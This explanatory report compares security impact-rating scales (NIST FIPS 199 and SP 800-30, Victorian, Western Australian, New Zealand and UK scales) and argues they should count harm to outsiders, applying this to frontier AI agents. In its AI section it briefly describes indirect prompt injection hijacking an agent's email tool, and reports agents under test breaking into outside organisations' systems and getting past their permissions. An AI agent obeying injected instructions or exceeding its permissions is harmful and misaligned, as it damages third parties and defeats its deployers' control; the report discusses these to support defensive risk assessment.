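# Counting harm to third parties and the public when rating the potential impact of frontier AI deployments

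## What impact categorisation is and whose harm it counts

Impact categorisation means rating a system by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, so that an organisation can match its safeguards to that harm. The ratings are called impact levels, and a common scale has three: low, moderate and high. US government agencies have rated their computer systems this way for more than two decades. Some methods count mainly harm to the organisation that runs the system, while others also count harm to other organisations, the nation and the public. The list of parties whose harm a method counts is its scope of impact. A highly capable AI system could do most of its damage outside the company that runs it, so the choice of scope can greatly change its level.

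Organisations rate their systems because they cannot protect all of them equally well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security standards for US federal computer systems outside national security. When it announced one of its guides, NIST's Ron Ross said, "we cannot protect everything we own or manage to the highest degree". Managers use ratings to decide where to spend money and attention. Systems must be rated before anything goes wrong, because access restrictions, backups and monitoring are of little use if they are added after the failure.

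The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 required NIST to write a standard for categorising US federal information systems and to set minimum security requirements for each category. That standard is NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199. Agencies categorise a system under FIPS 199 and then select security controls to match its impact level (NIST, 2006). They start from a baseline, which NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines as a predefined set of controls, and tailor it to their needs.

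NIST's rule on categorisation, which The Art of Service's *RA-2 Security Categorization* reproduces, also requires the agency to check that the authorising official has reviewed and approved the level. That official is the senior person who takes formal responsibility for running the system. NIST gave consistent reporting to Congress and the White House budget office as one purpose of the common scale. Setting the level too low at the start therefore leads to both weaker controls and a misleading report.

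An agency sets a system's impact level by assessing it against three security objectives. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that people can access and use it reliably and in time. For each objective, the agency rates the impact of a loss as low if the adverse effect would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

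FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The system holds sensor data and routine administrative records. Losing the confidentiality of the sensor data would have no impact, but losing its integrity or availability would have a high impact. The administrative records are rated low on all three of these security objectives. The system's rating on each objective is the highest rating among its types of information, a rule called the high-water mark, so the system is low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because they think disclosing the system's inner workings would do more than limited harm. *Selecting security control baselines*, a copy of NIST guidance, explains that under a later standard, FIPS 200, agencies apply the high-water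 mark again across the three objectives to get one level for the whole system. The plant's control system is therefore high-impact.

### Impact, likelihood and risk

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30, 2012) defines impact as the amount of harm that follows if something goes wrong, and likelihood as the probability that it will go wrong within a stated period. It defines risk as a combination of the two.

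Suppose that a company's payment system fails about once in 50 years and that each failure costs $50 million. Its booking system fails 200 times a year, at $5,000 a time. The expected loss is the same for both:

- payment system: $50 million × 1/50 = $1 million a year
- booking system: $5,000 × 200 = $1 million a year

Under the sample scales in SP 800-30, the two systems also have the same level of risk. For accidents and errors, NIST suggests rating likelihood as very high if the event happens more than 100 times a year, and very low if it happens less than once in ten years. If $50 million is a major loss to this company and $5,000 a minor one, the payment system has high impact and very low likelihood, while the booking system has low impact and very high likelihood. NIST's table for combining likelihood and impact gives low risk in both cases. Impact categorisation uses only the impact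 levels, so it still rates the payment system high and the booking system low.

A company that chose its safeguards by risk alone could give a possible catastrophe the same protection as a daily nuisance because it estimated that the catastrophe was unlikely. In NIST's table, even a very high impact is rated low risk when the likelihood is very low. This rating depends on a good likelihood estimate, but NIST warns that these estimates are scores based on assessors' evidence, experience and judgement, not likelihoods in the statistical sense. Assessors can use historical records for accidents, but for attacks they have to guess at an adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. A new kind of system has little history of accidents or attacks. Impact estimates are uncertain too, but they require assessors to judge only what could happen, not how often.

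Leaving likelihood out means that a remote worst case gets the same impact level as a likely one. The federal scheme limits this problem in two ways. The definitions in FIPS 199 cover harm that "could be expected" from a loss, not every harm one can imagine. Agencies are also to combine the category with information on threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk, so likelihood is considered at that later step, although it cannot lower the impact level.

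### Operations, assets, individuals, and then everyone else

FIPS 199 defines all three impact levels in terms of harm to "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals". The definitions do not restrict individuals to staff, and a footnote includes the loss of privacy that the law protects, so a citizen whose tax records leak counts. The definitions leave out harm to other organisations and to the country as a whole. NIST added that agencies must apply them within the context of "the overall national interest", which covers matters such as security, foreign relations, the economy and essential services, as a government defines them. But none of the three levels includes a measure of that interest, so an agency that wanted to count it would have to work out how.

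Eight years later NIST kept the same grades of severity but lengthened the list of those whose harm counts. SP 800-30 defines an event as high impact if it could be expected to have a severe or catastrophic effect on the organisation's operations, its assets, individuals, "other organizations, or the Nation". NIST also asks assessors to look for threats "directed through organizations against other organizations", in which an attacker uses one organisation's system to target another.

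The longer list in SP 800-30 can change a system's rating. An intruder might take over a small haulage firm's badly guarded server and use it to shut down a port for a week. The firm's lorries would keep running, it would lose nothing of value, and nobody would be hurt. The firm could fairly have rated that server low under the FIPS 199 definitions, but not under the SP 800-30 list, because a week's closure is a severe effect on the port.

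For much of government, the two lists probably lead to the same rating, since an agency's mission is to serve people outside it. The power plant would rate its control system high because distributing power is one of its primary functions, and a failure that stopped distribution would also hurt its customers. Harm to the mission is then a proxy for harm to outsiders. The proxy fails when a system does its owner's job well enough but harms someone else in the process. It is also weaker for a private company, whose primary functions need not include protecting anyone.

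A scale that measures harm against the organisation's own functions also changes with the organisation. Clayton State University, for example, found that the federal definitions did not scale well to a campus, so its *FIPS 199* uses the university's own versions of low, moderate and high, written to match its goals better. This is a sensible way to protect a university, but it makes less sense for an outsider, whose loss is the same size whatever the goals of the organisation that caused it.

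The 2012 guide, SP 800-30, does not replace the 2004 standard, FIPS 199. NIST lists no later version of FIPS 199, and agencies set the category with FIPS 199 and assess risk with SP 800-30. Federal agencies must comply with FIPS 199, which has the shorter list, and may not waive it. SP 800-30 has the longer list but is guidance, and NIST leaves organisations free to adapt its scales or not to use them.

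The notes to NIST's categorisation rule partly close this gap. According to the copy in Tenable's *RA-2*, organisations "also consider" possible harm to other organisations and, in line with the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and presidential directives on homeland security, possible harm at the national level. In *Protective Security Risk Management*, the UK's National Protective Security Authority similarly suggests that an organisation can base an asset's criticality on the harm its loss would do to "both your business and third parties".

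Even the wider scope is unclear about which outsiders it covers. NIST's examples of who can suffer harm are officials, system owners, and people or groups that rely on the organisation. It sums them up as anyone with a "vested interest" in the organisation's operations, assets or individuals, including partner organisations and the nation. A port that has never heard of the haulage firm has no such interest. The term "other organizations" in the rating scale would cover the port, but an assessor working from the list of stakeholders could easily miss it.

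### Frontier AI and the people around it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the agents built on them. An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so it can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deploying body is the organisation that puts the AI system to use. An affected third party is any person or organisation that a deployment could harm, other than its developer, deploying body or user.

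Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to order medicines. The company that trained the agent's model is the developer, the hospital group is the deploying body, and the pharmacists who instruct the agent are its users. The affected third parties might include a patient who never uses the agent, a supplier whose website crashes under the agent's requests, and a hospital in the next town that runs short because the agent has bought up the stock. FIPS 199 covers the patient as an individual, but the supplier and the other hospital are covered only under the wider scope.

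Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that developed it, including before public release. For example, the company's engineers may have an agent write software for them, or may test its hacking skills. Both uses should count as deployments for impact categorisation, even though neither involves a customer and people wouldn't ordinarily call a test a deployment. Outsiders are exposed to harm as soon as a capable model is running with tools and some route to the outside world. A test run can have both, and in 2026 agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. NIST's SP 800-30 similarly calls for organisations to assess the risk of ordinary systems throughout their life, starting with technology development. A developer that tests or uses its own model is therefore also the deploying body, and rating the possible harm begins before release.

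The wider scope raises two questions. The first is whether an organisation can apply it to frontier AI. NIST wrote its scales for information systems with an owner and a boundary, and it defined impact as the harm from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. That definition is an awkward fit for an agent that does damage while its owner's data stays intact. The second question is how anyone would find the affected third parties and hear them, when they may have no tie to the deploying body and may not know that the system exists. Hearing them requires consultation, which means seeking their views before a decision, in a way that could change it. Notification, which means telling people that something has happened to them or may happen, requires less of the deploying body, but the body still has to know whom to tell.

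## How existing scales rate harm to other organisations, the nation and the public

An assessor who accepts the longer list in SP 800-30, which counts other organisations and the nation, needs to know what harm to them looks like and how much of it makes a rating high. NIST covers both in an appendix on impact, where one table gives examples of harm and another defines five levels. The examples cover outsiders fairly well, but the definitions give little help in rating harm to them.

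### NIST's examples and levels

NIST lists three kinds of harm to other organisations: harm from breaking laws or contracts, direct financial costs, and damage to trust or reputation. It lists four kinds of harm to the nation: damage to a critical infrastructure sector, the government's inability to keep operating, damage to the country's standing with other governments and non-government bodies, and damage to its ability to achieve national objectives, including its security.

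NIST's list of harms to other organisations is shorter than its list for the organisation that runs the system. Only the latter includes being unable to perform its functions and losing buildings, equipment or intellectual property. The port that closed for a week because of a haulage firm's server would therefore be recorded as a financial cost, although the main harm was the closure itself. The listed harms are only examples, so an assessor can add the missing ones, but must think of them without a prompt from the list.

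The five levels run from very low to very high. NIST gives each a band of scores out of 100 and a single score out of ten:

- very high (96–100, or 10): multiple severe or catastrophic effects
- high (80–95, or 8): a severe or catastrophic effect
- moderate (21–79, or 5): a serious effect
- low (5–20, or 2): a limited effect
- very low (0–4, or 0): a negligible effect

Each definition applies to everyone on the longer list. NIST then explains "severe or catastrophic" with four examples: the organisation cannot perform one or more of its primary functions, its assets suffer major damage, there is a major financial loss, or people die or suffer life-threatening injuries. The examples for the moderate and low levels are milder versions of these. None of the examples mentions another organisation or the nation. NIST does not specify who bears the financial loss, but the surrounding examples suggest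 it is the organisation itself.

An assessor can therefore list a county-wide power cut as damage to critical infrastructure and still not know whether to rate it limited, serious or severe. The assessor could apply the organisation's own test to the outsider and ask whether the other organisation lost a primary function. This works for the port, which clearly lost one, but less well for a country, because nobody has a short list of a country's primary functions or a rule for how many people must lose one.

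Another problem is that the top level depends on the number of severe effects, not their size. An accident that killed one worker and destroyed the company's data centre would have two severe effects and rate very high. One that killed 10,000 people and did no other damage could rate only high, if the assessor counted the deaths as a single effect. This rarely matters when a company rates its own systems, but it matters a lot for harm to the public, where the scale would need to cover the range from one death to 10,000.

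### Business impact levels

Australian, New Zealand and British officials have written more detailed scales, which they call business impact levels. A typical one is a grid, with a row for each kind of harm and a column for each level. The Australian state of Victoria has a good example in OVIC's *Victorian Protective Data Security Framework Business Impact Levels* (2019), which the state's information commissioner publishes for public bodies. They use it to rate the harm that would follow if someone compromised their information. The rows that matter most here are these, with level 0, which means no impact, left out:

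| Row | Level 1, minor | Level 2, limited | Level 3, major | Level 4, serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's annual operating budget | Loss under 1% | Over 1% to 10% | Over 10% to 20%, or a short-term material effect on the state's finances or economy | 20% or more, or long-term damage to the state's finances or economy |
| Private businesses and other non-government organisations | None | Undermines one's financial viability | Undermines their short-term viability | Undermines their long-term viability, or the financial stability of an industry sector |
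| Injury | None | Injury that does not threaten life | Irreversible or life-threatening injury, or a death | Widespread fatalities, or the death of people doing work critical to the state |

Unlike NIST's levels, the private business row measures harm to an outside organisation by that organisation's own ability to survive, and it goes up to the stability of a whole industry, which OVIC explains as several major organisations in the same industry. It is still a rough measure because level 2 has no time period, so an assessor could struggle to distinguish it from the short-term damage of level 3. The row also covers only businesses based in Australia or owned by Australians, so it does not count the collapse of a foreign supplier.

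In the injury row, one death is level 3 and widespread fatalities are level 4, but the scale doesn't specify how many deaths count as widespread. A death can also reach level 4 if the victim was doing work that affects the operation of Victoria. This makes sense for a state worried about continuity, but it means the scale rates some deaths partly by how useful the victim was to the government.

Other rows cover less personal harms to the public. For emergency services, the level depends on whether local, state or national managers have to move resources to maintain the expected service. For public order, OVIC gives protests as an example of level 3 and riots as an example of level 4.

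Level 5 is "exceptionally grave damage to the national interest", and every row at that level refers the assessor to the national government's own rules, the Commonwealth's Protective Security Policy Framework. OVIC's definition of the national interest ranges from national security and foreign relations to economic wellbeing, heritage and culture. It tells organisations to use the national framework for any information that could affect those matters, whatever the level. This suits a federal country, where a state should not be ranking national secrets. An organisation that copied the Victorian grid for its own use would have to write its own top level, which should cover the worst harm to the public.

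The Western Australian Government's *Business Impact Levels Tool* (2026) covers even less of the range. It stops at "limited damage" and refers anything worse to the Commonwealth's procedures. It defines limited damage to an agency's assets or budget as $10 million to $100 million. In the row for the economy, limited damage includes undermining the financial viability of one or more people or minor companies. Bankrupting a shopkeeper therefore gets the same rating as a $100 million loss to an agency. This makes sense because the agency would probably survive and the shop would not. Agencies may skip rows that do not apply to them and may add rows, but they may not remove any. This rule is useful for a scale that covers harm to outsiders, because it stops an agency from deleting the rows that would raise its rating.

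New Zealand has at least two scales, which rank loss of life differently. In a table that pairs six impact levels with security classifications, the New Zealand Government puts information whose compromise could lead to loss of life at level 3. It defines levels 4 to 6 entirely by damage to security, defence and international relations. The New Zealand Government's *Assess the impacts of risks happening*, which gives example scales for government project risks, puts loss of life at the highest of five levels. It also reserves its upper levels for effects that reach several organisations, although it treats damage to the minister's reputation as severe in itself. The classification table is meant to protect secrets and the project scale to help run projects, so each gives its highest rating to the harm that matters most for its purpose.

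The former UK scale covered harm to the public most fully. *Technical Risk Assessment* (2009), a security standard from Her Majesty's Government (HMG), has levels from 0 to 6 and separate tables for defence, public order, the economy, public services, infrastructure and the individual citizen. HMG wrote the tables "from the perspective of UK society" so that officials could compare harm across sectors. Government departments had to use the scale, and HMG recommended it to other organisations. An assessor could rate a burst water main by the number of people left without water, or the leak of an abuse victim's address by the danger to the victim.

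These differences are large enough to make a level meaningless without the name of its scale:

| Scale | One death | Failure of one small outside business | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | High, the fourth of five levels | No measure | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects |
| OVIC | Level 3 of 5 | Level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how the assessor reads "viability" | Left to the national framework |
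| Western Australian Government | Above the scale | Limited damage | Left to the national framework |
| New Zealand Government, project risks | Level 5 of 5 | No measure | Loss of life, or severe disruption across several organisations |
| HMG | Level 5 of 6 | Level 3 of 6 | Widespread loss of life, or damage to the economy of over £10 billion |

HMG also handled unlikely catastrophes differently from NIST, whose sample table can reduce a very high impact to a low risk. HMG's assessors combined the impact level with a threat level, which reflected the attacker's capability and motivation. They rated a system at impact level 5 or 6 as at least medium risk even when the threat was negligible.

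### The high-water mark

Under the high-water mark, one high rating is enough to make a whole system high-impact. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) explain in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* that NIST applies the rule across confidentiality, integrity and availability because the three depend on each other, so a failure of one usually affects the rest. An intruder who steals an administrator's password breaches confidentiality and can then use the password to alter records or switch the system off, a risk that an average of the three ratings would hide.

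Their guide, SP 800-60, also applies the rule to networks. A network holds little information of its own, so it gets the highest impact level of any system it supports. An office network, for example, becomes high-impact when someone connects a high-impact system to it.

HMG used a similar rule across kinds of harm. If a transport system failed, both the transport row and the finance row might apply, and the assessor had to choose the worse of the two. In symbols, if a scale has n rows with ratings r₁ to rₙ, the overall level is

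L = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

Adding a row for a new group of outsiders can raise L or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Suppose a system scores 2 out of 10, or low, on nine of NIST's impact scores, and a new row for the nation scores 8, or high. The average is (9 × 2 + 8) / 10 = 2.6, which is still close to low, but the high-water mark takes the maximum, which is 8. The decision to add one row can therefore affect the result more than careful scoring of the other nine.

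Stine and colleagues' reason for the rule does not apply to these rows, because harm to the port does not spread back to the haulage firm in the way that a stolen password leads to altered records. A simpler reason for taking the maximum across victims is that if a failure could kill people outside the company, the safeguards have to be good enough to prevent those deaths, even if the company's own losses would be small.

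Whether an agency adds such a row depends on its instructions, and the guide's instruction is weak. For each of the three security objectives, Stine and colleagues ask what an attacker could do to "agency operations, agency assets, or individuals", but not to other organisations or the nation. They mention both near the end, in a list of extra material that agencies "may consider" adding to their security plans. NIST's rule on categorisation calls for agencies to consider harm to other organisations and at the national level, and one item on the list is the result. The guide therefore gives agencies a place to record this harm, but no question or measure for assessing it.

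The guide also accounts for some harm to outsiders through adjustments to a system's rating. Agencies may raise a system's level if other systems depend on it. Stine and colleagues give the example of weather data, which is harmless in most uses but critical when air traffic controllers rely on it. They also advise close attention wherever a failure could affect critical infrastructure, and warn that attackers can use an agency's system as a proxy for attacks on others. An agency that took all of this seriously would catch many of the harms that the main questions miss, but a hurried assessor can skip an adjustment more easily than a row in a table.

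### A payroll system rated twice

Suppose a large British payroll company runs several systems, including an old one that pays 60,000 workers at 300 small and medium-sized employers but brings in only 3% of the company's revenue. To rate this system, the company imagines ransomware that disables it for ten days, starting the day before the monthly payday.

The company first counts only harm to itself. *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report, takes this approach, valuing each asset by what it contributes to the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. It considers outsiders mainly as customers, regulators and partners whose good opinion the enterprise needs. The company would still be paying everyone on its other systems, so its mission would survive. It would spend £2 million on refunds and overtime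 and expect its reputation to recover. On HMG's scale, this is level 2, a significant financial loss to a business.

The company then uses HMG's other rows to rate the same ten days for everyone else:

- Clients: at one small employer the unpaid staff walk out, and the firm loses its main contract and closes. The loss of a small business is level 3.
- Workers: 60,000 people go without a wage, and many fall behind on their rent. A substantial loss of income that causes hardship to a significant group is level 4.
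- The public: one client runs ambulances, and some of its crews stop coming to work. Managers have to move other crews around the county to cover for them, which is level 3.

Under the high-water mark, the system goes from level 2 to level 4, which raises its risk rating from medium to high against a threat that HMG would call severe. If a patient died because an ambulance came late, the system would go to level 5.

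An assessor could dispute the workers' rating, because their wages are only delayed and HMG's level 3 covers a loss of income with a short-term effect on one person's way of life. The argument for level 4 therefore depends on the number of people affected and the hardship they suffer, and the company would have to judge both. The amount of money involved is a poor guide to the harm. If the average monthly wage is £2,000, the outage delays £120 million. If every worker borrowed the full amount for ten days at 20% a year, the interest would come to about £660,000, or a third of the company's own loss. A scale that only added up costs would rank the workers' harm below the company's, even though the company would be fine and some of the workers could lose their homes.

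A scale can also count harm to some parties outside the company and leave out others. FIPS 199 counts individuals, so a company that used its definitions would have to consider the workers, but it could still ignore the client that closed. The client might have rated the same system very differently. Stine and colleagues write that the permanent loss of a payroll database would be catastrophic for almost any agency.

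To rate the wider harm, the company needs information it may not have. It knows how many people it pays, but it may not know how many of them have no savings, or that one client runs ambulances.

### Rating an event after it happens

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit backed by the insurance industry, rates cyber events after they happen, whereas all the scales above rate what could happen. It puts each major event into one of five categories, with 5 the worst, based on the event's cost to the UK and the number of British organisations affected. It considers only events that could cost more than £100 million and that affect several organisations.

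In spring 2025, attackers disrupted the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. The Centre treated the two attacks as one event, estimated the cost at £270 million to £440 million, and put it in category 2. Later that year an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. The Centre estimated the cost at £1.9 billion, counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, including suppliers and dealers, and put the event in category 3.

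The Centre's method counts a supplier's loss in the same way as the carmaker's, so it covers the whole country without a separate row for outsiders. It also separates the retail and carmaking events, whereas HMG's scale would put both at level 5 for damage to the economy, which runs from hundreds of millions of pounds to £10 billion.

The Centre categorises an incident too late to help anyone choose safeguards for the system that failed, so its categories are more useful as evidence for the next rating. A manufacturer that has assumed a shutdown would barely affect its suppliers can compare that assumption with the Jaguar Land Rover estimate. The method is weaker for harm to people because it counts organisations and money. An attack on a hospital that killed patients at little financial cost could get a low category or none. The payroll outage would also get no category, although it reached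 level 4 on HMG's scale.

### Faults in the scales

Most of the scales rely on words such as "serious", "major" and "widespread" without quantifying them. HMG was unusually open about this, telling assessors that "medium term" might mean two to five days in one setting and up to three years in another. It let them choose the period as long as they could justify it, and a system owner who wants a low rating could use that freedom. In OVIC's row for physical and material assets, levels 3 and 4 have the same wording, so an assessor cannot tell them apart. The New Zealand Government's simple project scale calls an impact moderate if it would "moderately" compromise an objective, which is circular.

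Even a detailed scale can contradict itself. HMG's table for trade puts undermining the financial viability of a number of small businesses at level 2, while its table for public services puts an economic loss that destroys a number of small businesses at level 4. Undermining a business is not quite the same as destroying it, but two levels is a wide gap for such a fine distinction, and an assessor who looked at only one table could easily choose the wrong level. HMG's instruction to take the worst relevant category helps only if the assessor finds both tables.

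The steps between levels are also unequal. HMG's bands for losses to public finances end at these sums:

- level 1: £10,000
- level 2: £1 million
- level 3: several million pounds
- level 4: £100 million
- level 5: £10 billion

The ceiling rises a hundredfold from level 1 to level 2 and again from level 4 to level 5, but only a hundredfold in total from level 2 to level 4. This uneven spacing is tolerable if the levels only sort systems into groups, but adding or averaging them is a mistake because a difference of one level has no fixed meaning. NIST's scores make this mistake more likely. On its scale of 0 to 100, 59 whole-number scores are "moderate" and only five are "very high", so 75 looks much worse than 25 although both are "moderate". NIST cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement".

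Over-classification, or rating systems higher than they deserve, is a particular danger of the high-water mark. Suppose a system deserves a low rating on all ten rows of a scale, and assessors wrongly rate any given row as moderate one time in 20. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten rows are rated correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the system gets a moderate rating about 40% of the time. With 15 rows, this rises to about 54%. Errors in the other direction do much less to offset this, because underrating a row lowers the overall rating only if that row alone sets it. The 5% error rate is only an illustration, but at any error rate, widening the scope produces more false alarms as well as capturing more real harms.

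One way to check for over-classification is to compare the results with how rare the scale's designers expected each level to be. OVIC expects only a small number of Victorian public bodies to handle level 3 information, and an extremely limited number to handle level 4. If half of them reported level 4, some would be overrating their information. HMG tried to weaken the link between a high level and the most expensive treatment. Information at level 5 for confidentiality did not automatically need a SECRET marking, especially if the level came from gathering many harmless records in one place.

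Scales that rate a loss as a percentage of the organisation's budget are the least suited to covering harm to others. Under OVIC's budget row, a $5 million loss is level 4 for a body that spends $20 million a year (25% of its budget) but level 1 for one that spends $1 billion (0.5%). This is a fair measure of how well the body could absorb the loss itself. When someone outside bears the loss, however, the larger the organisation, the more harm it can do before its rating rises. OVIC limits this problem by including the state's finances in the same row and giving private businesses a separate row.

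Fixed sums fail in the opposite direction. Western Australia's limited damage starts at $10 million, so an agency with a budget of $8 million could lose all of it without reaching that level on the finance row. The New Zealand Government's project scale uses both kinds of measure, and the two can differ widely. On that scale, an impact is severe if yearly operating costs rise by more than 12% or there is a one-off cost of more than $100,000. For an agency that costs $100 million a year to run, 12% is $12 million, 120 times the fixed sum.

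A scale that counts harm to outsiders probably needs a fixed sum for the total loss to society and a separate test of how much each victim can bear. HMG's tables came close to this. They had bands in pounds for harm to the economy and rows for bankruptcy and lost homes, and they did not depend on the budget of the organisation that ran the system.

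## What changes when the system rated is a frontier AI system

Officials wrote the older scales with payroll databases, control rooms and records offices in mind. They assumed that harm starts with lost, altered or unavailable information, that a system has one known purpose, that each organisation can rate itself alone, that few systems reach the top level, and that a system leads to harm without an outsider's decision in between. All of these assumptions fail for frontier AI, some more badly than others.

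### Harm without any loss of information

An AI system can hurt people even when its information stays secret, correct and available. A user can use a working model for harm, or a working agent can do something harmful that nobody wanted.

Misuse of this kind is already common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by an international group of researchers and companies, many of them Chinese, describes criminals who used synthetic speech to pose as technical support staff and persuade people to pay fees or install malware. Someone else made a fake video in which a candidate seemed to withdraw from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. Neither required breaching the AI system.

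An agent's own mistakes can have the same character. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents change software engineering, explains that an agent can do the wrong thing even when its code is correct, because it misreads the user's intent, picks the wrong tool, loses track of the context or acts with too much autonomy. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document or web page that the agent will read (indirect prompt injection) and make it use a legitimate email tool against the tool's owner. In one set of tests, these attacks worked about 24% of the time on agents built with GPT-4, a model from 2023. That result is too old to be strong evidence about current agents, but this kind of attack is still possible.

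FIPS 199 covers some of this harm. If the hijacked agent emails out the deploying body's private files, that is a loss of confidentiality. If it sends fraudulent invoices to strangers instead, the deploying body's files are intact and an assessor following FIPS 199 has nothing to rate. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are also information, so a developer could rate their confidentiality high because a thief might use the stolen model for fraud. But if a paying customer used the same model for the same fraud, the developer would have lost no information, and on a strict reading the fraud would not count.

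*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) updated NIST's security process for AI without closing this gap. It comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. It revised three of the process's seven steps (preparing, selecting controls and assessing controls) and described the others, including categorisation, as "largely unaffected". That makes sense for its purpose of protecting AI-enabled systems from attackers, but much less sense for protecting outsiders from those systems. It also reproduces a NIST list of 12 AI risks, of which only data privacy fits comfortably under confidentiality, integrity and availability. The others include easier access to weapons information, false statements that mislead users, and harmful bias.

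An assessor can fix this with a fairly small change, by keeping the three objectives and also asking what harm the system could do to anyone while it is working and nobody has broken into it. SP 800-30 already has a place for the answers, because its users rate events. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) suggest entering each foreseeable misuse as a threat event in an SP 800-30 assessment. They wrote their paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, at the University of California, Berkeley, as a resource for NIST.

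For an agent, the event to rate is often a long series of actions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that assessors examine how an agent makes and revises plans, selects tools and changes its environment over the whole sequence, because checking individual outputs is not enough. For example, each medicine order placed by the hospital group's agent from the first section could be valid and small, so an assessor who looked at any single order would rate its impact low, even though the orders together cause a shortage at the hospital in the next town.

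### The model, the deployment or the permissions

A federal information system has an owner, a boundary and a purpose, so there is little doubt about what the agency should rate. But one frontier model can summarise minutes for a parish council, order medicines for a hospital group and look for security holes in a bank's systems. An assessor could rate the model itself, each deployment according to its purpose, or each deployed model together with its tools and permissions.

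An advantage of rating the model is that the developer knows it best and has to rate it only once. The rating can cover stolen weights, misuse that any customer could commit, and faults that every deployment inherits. But it is the same for the parish council's deployment and the bank's. NIST gives a network the highest impact level of any system it supports. Extending that rule to models would make this problem worse, because one customer with a dangerous use would make the model high-impact for every customer.

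Governments have mostly rated uses of AI instead. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives several examples. A 2024 White House memo required US agencies to identify the uses of AI that affected safety or rights, until another memo replaced it in April 2025. Canada requires impact assessments for certain automated administrative decisions, and the EU AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems. Rating uses distinguishes the parish council from the bank, but someone must first list a general-purpose model's uses. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that developers classify each reasonably foreseeable type of use, misuse and abuse, or at least the broad categories. They point out that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, classified only one use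 of GPT-3 in its guide to rating AI systems, although the model had many.

Purpose is also a weak guide to what an agent can do. Suppose that two firms use the same model to summarise meetings. The first firm's assistant can only read one folder. The second firm's assistant also has an email account, the staff directory and a command line, in case they are useful. Rating by purpose gives both assistants the same level, even though the second could send a confidential file to every client, or attack a supplier's server if it followed an injected instruction.

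The World Internet Conference similarly finds that risk depends on specialised capabilities, tool use and how systems work together, as well as on model size. Madkour, Newman and colleagues published a separate Berkeley profile for AI agents in February 2026. They consider model-centred approaches inadequate for agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

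*Recursive Governance* (2026), whose examples come from finance, has a scoring method based on access. It uses three ingredients:

- Impact runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only retrieves information scores 1, one whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker with real authority scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10.
- Autonomy runs from 1 to 5. An agent that needs approval for every action scores 1, one whose logs a person reviews daily scores 3, and one whose individual actions nobody reviews scores 5.
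- Each tool belongs to one of four severity classes, and each class has a weight. The tool score depends on how many tools of each class the agent has.

The method counts the tools that the organisation has registered for the agent, whether or not the agent uses them. This suits impact categorisation, which is about what could happen. However, the method counts only financial or operational harm as impact. The head of the business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer signs it. A firm could follow the method and still give a low score to an agent that could harm only third parties.

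| Unit | What a rating can capture | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stolen weights, misuse by any customer, faults that all deployments share | The difference between harmless and dangerous deployments |
| Deployment, by purpose | How much people depend on the task | Harm that the tools allow outside the task |
| Deployed model with tools and permissions | What the system can reach and change | Harm spread thinly over many deployments |

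The deployed model, together with its tools and permissions, is probably the best unit to rate when choosing safeguards. Those tools and permissions determine much of what the system can do to outsiders, and the deploying organization can change them. The developer should still rate the model separately, to cover harms that no single deploying organization can see. A developer that uses its own model internally would have to do both ratings.

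This choice creates two problems. First, some agents got past their permissions in 2026, so the assessor has to ask what the agent could reach if one control failed. Second, the rating can quickly go out of date. In their 2022 guidance, Barrett and colleagues recommend reassessing at key milestones or at set intervals, such as once a year, and deciding in advance which events should prompt another assessment. For an agent, those events should include getting a new tool or a wider permission. The second firm's assistant may have started out like the first firm's and gained its command line long before any annual review.

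### Many small losses from one fault

Suppose that 30,000 deploying bodies use the same model to process invoices, and an update causes it to misread a common date format. Each body loses $50,000 in late fees, duplicate payments and staff time. For a medium-sized company this is a minor financial loss, so each of them would rate the impact low on NIST's scale. The total is

30,000 × $50,000 = $1.5 billion

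On HMG's scale, this would be level 5 of 6 for damage to the economy. Every deploying body measured its own loss correctly, but no assessor was responsible for adding up the losses.

The high-water mark takes the highest individual rating, so if a fault harms 30,000 people and the harm to each is rated low, the overall rating is still low. When a fault harms many people at once, the rating should also reflect the total harm.

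An average also hides the difference between separate faults and a shared one. Suppose each of 30,000 organizations has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs it $50,000. If the faults are unrelated, about 300 organizations have one each year, usually between 265 and 335, and together they lose about $15 million. If all 30,000 share the fault, then on average 99 years out of 100 pass without a loss and the other one costs $1.5 billion. The expected loss is $15 million a year in both cases, but banks, insurers and repair staff could cope with 300 affected organizations spread over a year much more easily than with 30,000 at once.

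Customers of the same model don't all fail together, because they use different versions, instructions and checks, so the example is an upper bound. If only one body in ten shares the fault, the total is $150 million, which is still 3,000 times the loss to any one body.

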